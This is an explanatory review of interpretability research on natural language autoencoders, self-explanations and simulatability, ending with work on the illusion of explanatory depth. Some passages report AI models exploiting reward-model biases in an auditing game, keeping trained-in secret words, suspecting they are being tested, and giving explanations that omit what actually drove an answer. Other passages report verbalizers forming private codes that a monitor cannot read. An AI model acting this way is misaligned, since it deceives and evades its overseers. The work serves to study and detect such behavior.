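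Training the two copies directly doesn't work well, because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the four or five features of the text a language model would use to predict what comes next. Claude gets only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the model's processing. The verbalizer learns to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, the FVE is usually between 0.3 and 0.4.

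The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each gets a higher reward the closer its reconstruction is to the original. If three descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the third more likely and the first less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations from the new descriptions. The reward doesn't require readable English, so a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. In early runs without a warm start, some text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

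This stage raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount to the FVE. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

### Evidence that the text carries information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLA descriptions to another model and asked it questions with known answers about the original text. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for the Opus 4.6 NLA rose from 83% to 86% during reinforcement learning, so the descriptions already contained most of the useful information after the warm start. Scores on other tests also improved. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all of these tests, so they show that the descriptions contain information, but not that an NLA is needed to get it.

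Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't report. They asked Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. They phrased each question in 32 ways. For almost every phrasing, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The advantage probably depends on the model being small, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the documents alone.

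In another test, researchers trained models to keep a secret word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping version and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

A verbalizer might also encode information in details such as word choice or paragraph order, which the reconstructor could learn to decode. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so they found little evidence of such a hidden code.

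They also tested whether editing a description could change what the model does. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two reconstructions as a direction to add to the model's activation. When they added enough of it, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", but the intervention succeeded only about half the time and some of the lines made little sense. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer already known to be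 involved in planning rhymes.

Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the push might just have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number although the user asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction, the model gave odd numbers much more often. They interpret this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward.

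Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker interpretation. The added direction contains the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if it had read in the prompt that even numbers were penalized. That would show that the activation affects the choice, but not that it represents a belief. Their objection seems right, because the experiment mainly tests whether the reconstructor can turn words into a direction that changes the model's choice, which it might do even if the original description was partly wrong.

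Audits provide more practical evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The language appeared in NLA descriptions well before the model used it, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They then found training examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

Anthropic also ran an auditing game with a version of Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which grade answers during training. The model had odd habits as a result, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and an AI auditor had to find the motive behind them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability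 tools. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model and had been exposed to the same documents about reward-model biases, so some of what it wrote may have come from memory of those documents instead of the activation.

Researchers also use NLA descriptions to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this suspicion in the descriptions for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same pattern would appear if the activations represented only the typical format of a benchmark.

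### How often the descriptions are false

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations, which are fluent but false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about ordinary passages. The passages supported 64% of claims about the general theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually related to the passage. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention.

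In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. They measured how well another model could classify the original text from the description alone, and how often it could pick the true continuation from ten candidates. They also counted the claims in the descriptions that the original text contradicted or didn't support.

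| Model under study | Classification accuracy | True continuation picked | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

The last column probably overstates how many claims are false about the activation, because a correct statement about which word the model expects next would count as unsupported if the text so far doesn't imply it. But many of the errors are made up. One passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that someone's real name was coming up, but then gave several wrong ones, including "Kristopher Ellis".

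This combination of a correct theme and invented details may reflect what the activation contains. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that simple probes recovered specific facts from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B only about a third as accurately as they recovered the general topic. If a detail such as a name isn't in the activation, a verbalizer that has learned to write detailed descriptions has to guess it.

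The reward does little to discourage such guesses. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and the reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This figure is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. Masking the descriptions' content words ruined the reconstruction, but paraphrasing the descriptions did not, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on the overall topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify false claims in a single description. They trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighboring tokens, and they read descriptions mainly for their themes.

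It is less clear whether more training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues reran the method on three open models and found that the rate rose along with the FVE. The two studies used different models, data and judges, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The claims did not become more accurate as the FVE rose in either study.

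Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests, by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones during a short final phase of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also found that training longer for reconstruction can make an NLA less useful. Performance at identifying a book's period and at revealing how the model was solving math problems peaked early, then declined while reconstruction kept improving.

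### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start relies on Claude's guesses, so in the summer of 2026 a group of researchers tested what happens if those guesses are wrong. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start. They called a claim plausible if it was true of the text, since nobody could check it against the model's computation.

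Irrelevant additions soon disappeared from the descriptions. In one version, every summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. The verbalizer learned to repeat this sentence but dropped it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Descriptions had a limited length, and a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart.

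In the main experiment, Claude had to identify the important features of each passage and then write false statements related to them. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, it wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The control used Claude's normal summaries, with the rest of the training unchanged. Another version of Claude then judged the claims on 1,000 new passages, giving partial credit for partly true claims.

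| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated the difference in FVE, but 99.3% of the claims from the false start remained implausible. It also reduced the control's plausible claims by nearly two-thirds. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that an NLA can reconstruct activations well without making plausible claims.

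The researchers suggested two explanations. One is that a few true details are enough. Even when Claude had to write falsehoods, it almost always quoted the passage's last word correctly, and the verbalizer learned to do the same. Earlier work had found that removing the paragraph about the last token ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affected it. An NLA trained with only that last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the control's 0.70.

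The other explanation is that the false claims contain information the reconstructor can learn to use. Claude's false claims may vary systematically with the text, so that passages about crafts lead to one kind and passages about sport to another. A reconstructor that learns this pattern can infer the topic from them. Both explanations could be true. Under the first, most of the description is filler that a reader could ignore. Under the second, the false claims carry useful information, but a reader who takes them literally will misunderstand it.

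The experiment used one small and fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic's standard setup for that model. Even the control, which had a higher FVE than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 (0.70 compared with 0.61), made far fewer plausible claims. Larger models may therefore confabulate less, but nobody has repeated the false start on a larger model. The results still show that FVE can be high even when nearly every claim is false.

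### What the reconstruction score certifies

Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose we swap the words "dog" and "cat" in every description from an accurate NLA, and have the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text. Every reconstruction stays the same, so the FVE does too. But a person who reads the descriptions will mistake every dog for a cat and vice versa.

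Paraphrasing wouldn't reveal such a swap, because a paraphrase of a sentence about a cat is still about a cat. A better test uses a second reconstructor that didn't train with the verbalizer. Dingeto ran this test on artificial data with known facts and found that all five pairs of models had developed private codes, in which false wording helped only the reconstructor that had trained with the verbalizer. For the released NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, Denamganaï found no sign that private codes made the descriptions harder for outsiders to use, but found some sign of them for Gemma-3-12B.

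The FVE can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point in any of four directions, called north, south, east and west. A description that narrows it down to north or south removes half the possibilities. But the two remaining directions cancel out, so the best single estimate is no more accurate than before, and the description earns no extra reward. Lek and colleagues changed the reward to account for the whole range of possible activations, which kept most of the gains in usefulness while limiting the growth in confabulation.

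Denamganaï also tested how well a language model could pick out the true account of a conversation from several alternatives after reading an NLA description. Scores are scaled so that 0% is the result with mismatched descriptions and 100% is perfect. When the alternatives came from other conversations, the reading model scored between 58% and 74% with descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B. When the alternatives were the true account with one or two details changed, it scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. It scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

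Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.7 means that one particular reconstructor can recover 70% of the variance in a set of activations from the verbalizer's text. It doesn't mean that 70% of the text's claims are true, or that the model uses the recovered part to choose its answer.

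Someone who wants to rely on a particular claim has to check it another way. Claims about the text are easy to check against the text, and the measured rates of false claims come from such checks. An auditor usually cares more about claims about what the model believes or intends, which can't be checked that way. Researchers can test some of these claims with interventions or trace them to training data, as Anthropic did with the Russian answers, but nobody has measured how often such claims are true.

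## Do explanations help anyone predict what a model will do?

Someone who understands why a model gave one answer should be better at predicting its answer to a similar question. Simulatability is how well an observer who has an explanation can predict what the model will do. Researchers can test it for any explanation that a person or another model can read, and they don't need to know the true causes of the model's behavior in advance.

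An accurate explanation can help people predict a model's behavior even when that behavior isn't sensible. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to explain themselves, gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This is a poor policy, but an auditor who was told it accurately could predict which harmless prompts the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

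### Measuring the gain

Researchers usually test explanations on counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an original prompt. A predictor, who may be a person or a language model, sees the original prompt, the model's answer and the altered prompt, then predicts the new answer. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it. The difference is the simulatability gain:

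gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalized gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 75% to 82%, it adds 7 percentage points out of a possible 25, which is a normalized gain of 28%. The same 7 points would count as 70% if accuracy had started at 90%. A normalized gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it misled the predictor more often than it helped. Without explanations, the predictor already uses its general knowledge and the model's first answer, so the baseline is fairly hard to beat.

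Mayne and colleagues treat the normalized gain as a measure of faithfulness. But an explanation can also improve predictions by citing something that correlates with the model's behavior without causing it.

### How well models explain their own answers

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families on yes-or-no decisions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. They built 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. For six of the datasets, they paired each record with another real record that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. This avoided the medically impossible patients that automatic editing can produce. They used five language models as predictors.

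Every model's explanations helped. The table gives the average accuracy of the five predictors for some of the models.

| Model explaining its answers | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
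| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

The first two rows show the lowest and highest gains in the study. Larger Qwen models explained themselves better than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size, and a model with 4 billion parameters did best overall.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. The normalized gain was 43% for diabetes diagnosis but only 6% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B had a normalized gain of −30%, meaning predictors did worse with them than without them. In a separate test on one model, the gain shrank as the second record differed from the first in more features. An explanation of one answer therefore helps mainly in predicting the model's answers to similar cases.

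Some answers were unpredictable because the models are partly random. To estimate the best possible score, Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions repeatedly and calculated the score of a predictor that always chose the most common answer. Its normalized gain would be 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations produced gains of 36% and 35%, a little under half of the maximum for Qwen and well under half for Gemma.

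The gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors were right 78% to 79% of the time without explanations and gained about 5 points with them, while the three weaker ones started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 to 12 points. The explanations closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for the strong predictors and about a third for the weak ones.

Explanations helped partly by correcting the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often a small change in the question would change the model's answer. Without explanations, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18%. An explanation could fix some of these errors just by making the first answer look well founded, even if it revealed little about how the model decides.

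### Explanations written by another model

If any plausible explanation would improve predictions, the improvement is weak evidence that a model's explanations reflect its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

| Model family | Own explanations | Another model's explanations |
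|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The numbers are normalized gains for the top three models in each family. In every family, a model's own explanations helped more than another model's, and the differences were statistically significant. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the person had joined, while Sonnet's also included low pay, age and education. Their predictions differed for a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors got this second case right when they read the model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

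Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The evidence supports this, but the advantage is small. Explanations from another model, which saw only the question and the answer, produced about nine-tenths of the gain in predictors' accuracy. The remaining tenth amounts to roughly one percentage point or less. The other model's explanations may have helped this much because different models weigh the facts about a patient or an employee in similar ways.

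### Explanations that misled every predictor

On 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong even after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call the explanations in those pairs highly misleading. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the commercial models. These figures probably overstate how often the explanation caused the errors, because they can include pairs that the predictors would have got wrong without it.

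In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. In the counterfactual, the women were straight ahead and the men were in the other lane. The stated principle again requires going straight, but GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Its two answers suggest that the victims' sex influenced the choice, which the explanation doesn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. The models answered each question only once, however, so chance could have played a part.

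The study found no general pattern of models hiding such influences. When predicting whether someone had a high income, models were most often misleading about pairs that differed in education or occupation. Differences in race, sex or age did not make them misleading more often.

### Unexpected behavior in real conversations

A patient record has only a few features, so an explanation that names two of them narrows the possibilities a lot. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used much messier cases. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellows program, built CHIVE, a system that finds odd behavior in ordinary conversations and tests what causes it.

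CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real users. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and, after each edit, measures how often the behavior occurs in 30 new responses. A separate judge checks whether these experiments support the agent's explanation of the behavior.

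In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, claiming for instance that it ran from 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses, but with "upper" and "lower" it did so 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the script made no difference. Gemma had apparently relied on what "max" and "min" usually mean instead of following the arithmetic.

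Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The edits in the true claims had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and those in the false claims by no more than 15. The false claims were hard to dismiss because the agent had thought each edit worth testing.

### Three interpretability tools that didn't help

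A predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about another model's activations; a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words; or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a description for each feature.

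The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Also an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
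| Also an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also gave no benefit for Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of tool calls and the amount of output, and ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to try to improve the prompts and settings, but none of this helped.

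The tools did influence the predictors. The NLA changed Opus's verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to "this edit will have no effect". These changes lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so they roughly canceled out.

In one of the cases where the NLA helped, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. Opus was judging the claim that adding an explicit requirement to reply in natural language would change the recommendation. The NLA descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can write text and those that can't, so Opus lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%. Adding the requirement had no effect.

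In another case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity. Its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter fell from 56% to 32%, but changing the default did matter.

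The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. Of 479 true claims, 3 (0.6%) came with a description that stated the causal link. Weaker hints appeared more often for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%), but adding them to the predictions from the conversation alone raised the AUROC by just 0.001.

### Why the tools had worked in auditing games

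All three kinds of tools had done well in earlier auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues think those games were easier because researchers had trained the hidden quirks into the models. Training a model to keep a secret word, for example, can leave that word active in the model even when the conversation never mentions it, so an auditor only has to look for a concept that doesn't belong. In the randomNum case, the predictor can already see "max" and "min" and has to work out whether they caused the error. A tool that lists the concepts in an activation is well suited to finding an out-of-place concept but not to working out what caused an error.

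Supporters of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four such successes from the paper that introduced NLAs, including a case in which Claude answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behavior to older Claude models and asked for possible causes. For every case, the models' first three guesses included the cause that researchers had found with the NLA in at least 60% of attempts, and usually in all of them. An NLA can still be useful for confirming a guess or scanning many conversations for something odd, but these cases don't show that it led researchers to ideas they would otherwise have missed.

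The negative result has limits. Predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would nearly amount to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This excluded ablation, patching and steering, which provide much of the best evidence for other explanations. The researchers also didn't test circuit-based tools, which are designed to trace how one part of a model influences another. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

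Nobody needs a tool to check these particular claims, because it is easier to edit the prompt and see what the model does. Karvonen and colleagues intend them as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed a model's behavior. The tools might do better on those questions, where the conversation contains fewer clues. But they failed on questions with known answers, which is a good reason to be cautious about their results on the others.

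### Self-explanations of unexpected behavior

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models could explain the behavior CHIVE had found. They asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they had acted as they did, and showed the explanations to five predictors of varying strength. The explanations didn't improve the predictions, unlike those in the study by Mayne and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Many of the behaviors in CHIVE are mistakes, and a model that doesn't notice its mistake is unlikely to explain it correctly.

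Models can also be wrong about why they make ordinary choices. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first on the list, the model picked it in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the show was last, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Models trained on thousands of these investigations to write open-ended explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Training worked better when a model only had to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change its behavior. Both Qwen models then predicted this about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation.

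That success didn't come from self-knowledge, because Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behavior as well as Qwen did when trained on the same data about Qwen. Qwen also predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did when both were trained on data about Llama. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found may therefore not extend to this broader set of behaviors, or it may need more training data to appear.

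### Planted hints and ordinary questions

Much of the earlier research on whether models explain themselves honestly relies on planted hints. Researchers add a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to a multiple-choice question. If the model's answer changes to B, the hint caused the change, and an honest explanation should mention it.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that lets a second model predict their answers to altered questions. In one set of experiments, the altered question was the same one without the hint. They scored the predictions with

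G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

where recall is the share of hint-driven answers that the second model identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers it correctly leaves alone. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. On one set of general-knowledge questions, hints changed 35% of the answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so a monitor that always reported no influence would be right 65% of the time. Its G-mean would be 0.

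Training raised the G-mean by about 35 points. On a set of logic questions, the monitor caught 87% of hint-driven answers, up from 12% before training, with false alarms below 3%. After training, the model would disclose that it was changing its answer to agree with the user.

Hase and Potts also used ordinary variations, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. On these, training improved prediction accuracy by only about 2 points. The two figures use different scores, so their ratio means little. Even the 2 points overstate how much the explanations improved. On two of the four datasets, a predictor that never saw the reasoning improved just as much, because the model's answers had become more consistent. On the other two, the benefit of reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3.0.

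Hints are easier to explain because the researchers choose the cause in advance and the model can admit it in one sentence. Most ordinary answers have no single cause. Training on hints didn't improve results on ordinary questions, and it barely helped with hints that an answer was wrong instead of right. Mayne and colleagues add that newer models follow planted hints less often, so these tests are becoming less informative about them. A high score on hints is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations cover the rest of its behavior.

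### Predictors that don't need the explanation

Testing people is expensive, so most of these studies use language models as predictors. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) examined what such predictors do with explanations of text classifiers, such as one that assigns a profession to a short biography. A language model can already recognize a surgeon's biography, so it can guess the classifier's answer by solving the task itself, without learning anything about the classifier.

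The classifier had got half the texts in each test set right and half wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct profession would match it half the time. On several datasets, predictors given only the task and the category names matched it more than 70% of the time, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of its errors. The predictors and the classifier may have made the same errors because the texts were ambiguous.

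Adding explanations made little difference. Two methods had the same average score, 0.712, on a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, although one gave a clearly more informative explanation for the category "dentist". It listed words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while the other listed academic terms such as "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the category. Explanations made the clearest difference on a harder task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Explicitly telling the predictor to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

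An earlier protocol replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_0" to prevent this shortcut, so the predictor had to learn what each label meant from examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates a different shortcut. They wrote a trivial explanation that linked each label to its real name, such as Class_0 to "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier works, but it scored higher than every real method because the predictor could again solve the task itself once it knew the names.

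They recommend including this trivial explanation as a baseline, testing more of the classifier's mistakes, and using several predictors. Their predictors were fairly small, with up to 15 billion parameters, and didn't reason before answering. Stronger predictors might make better use of explanations, but would also solve the task better without them.

The normalized gain solves part of the problem by excluding what the predictor could already work out without the explanation. It can't show whether a small gain means that the explanation contained little information or that the predictor ignored it. It also can't show whether a large gain comes from information about the model or about the task, which is why the comparison with other models' explanations matters.

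### Comparing kinds of explanation

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini saw a model's answer to one question and had to predict the model's exact answer to another about the same passage. The table gives the range of gains for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

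| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8 to 9 |
| A reason written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten in fluent prose | About 2 |
| The most influential word alone | −1 to 1 |

The rewritten evidence was easier to read but much less useful than a plain template that quoted the sentence.

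Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from information about the passage. Giving the predictor Llama's reasoning improved its predictions of Llama's answers by 24 points, but it also improved its predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18. For example, the reasoning might include the fact that the passage never mentions what the question asks about, which helps predict any competent model's answer.

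The ranking doesn't hold across studies. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), an earlier experiment on general-knowledge questions, found almost no difference between reasoning before the answer and reasons given afterward. The gains were 30 and 32 points for a weaker predictor, and 15 and 16 for a stronger one. For the Qwen models that Mayne and colleagues studied, short explanations addressed to the user worked better than the full reasoning, which was more than five times as long. The best kind of explanation seems to depend on the task and on how researchers write the altered questions.

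The experiment on general-knowledge questions also had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. The model predictor agreed with people on only about 60% of the questions, so language models were a poor substitute for them. Explanations raised the participants' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalized gain of about 5%, which is too small to be sure of in a study of this size. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

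## Why do explanations that account for little still convince people?

When Hong and Roth showed people GPT-4's explanations of its answers, the participants became much more confident in predicting the model's next answers but hardly more accurate. Psychologists have found a similar mismatch in studies of everyday devices and popular science. Interpretability methods have also produced convincing results that had little to do with what a network had learned.

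### Rating one's own understanding

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. In the procedure described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate all the items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterward, they rated their understanding of these four items lower than they had at the start.

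People tend to overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. In earlier studies, they overestimated this knowledge more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence can't be the whole reason. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again in three studies with 607 people in total. They preregistered the studies, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

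Ratings might also fall just because people reconsider when asked twice. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having people rate six items, explain one of them, and rate all six again. A comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows how far the average rating fell on the seven-point scale.

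| Task between the two ratings | Mechanical devices only | Devices, natural events and politics |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the item in question | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Explaining a different item | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Copying out a text | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Explaining lowered people's ratings by at most about a quarter of a point more than copying a text did. The effect is real but small in these experiments, although people may have remained overconfident even after lowering their ratings. Explaining a different item lowered the ratings at least as much as explaining the item itself. Failing to explain how snow forms seems to make people doubt their knowledge in general, including their knowledge of zippers.

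The illusion of understanding probably arises partly because people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a wireless speaker works but only wants to know how to connect a phone to it. Similarly, a reader who learns that a feature responds to mentions of Texas may feel that they know how the model uses it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that trust in an authority can strengthen the illusion, because people assume that an expert's shallow explanation is deep.

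These experiments mostly tested people without special training in the things they explained. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may have the same problem, since people often feel they understand something when they don't.

### Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008, Deena Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested whether irrelevant details make an explanation more satisfying. They used 18 findings from psychology, such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation for this was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants read versions that included the irrelevant detail that brain scans point to circuits in the frontal lobe.

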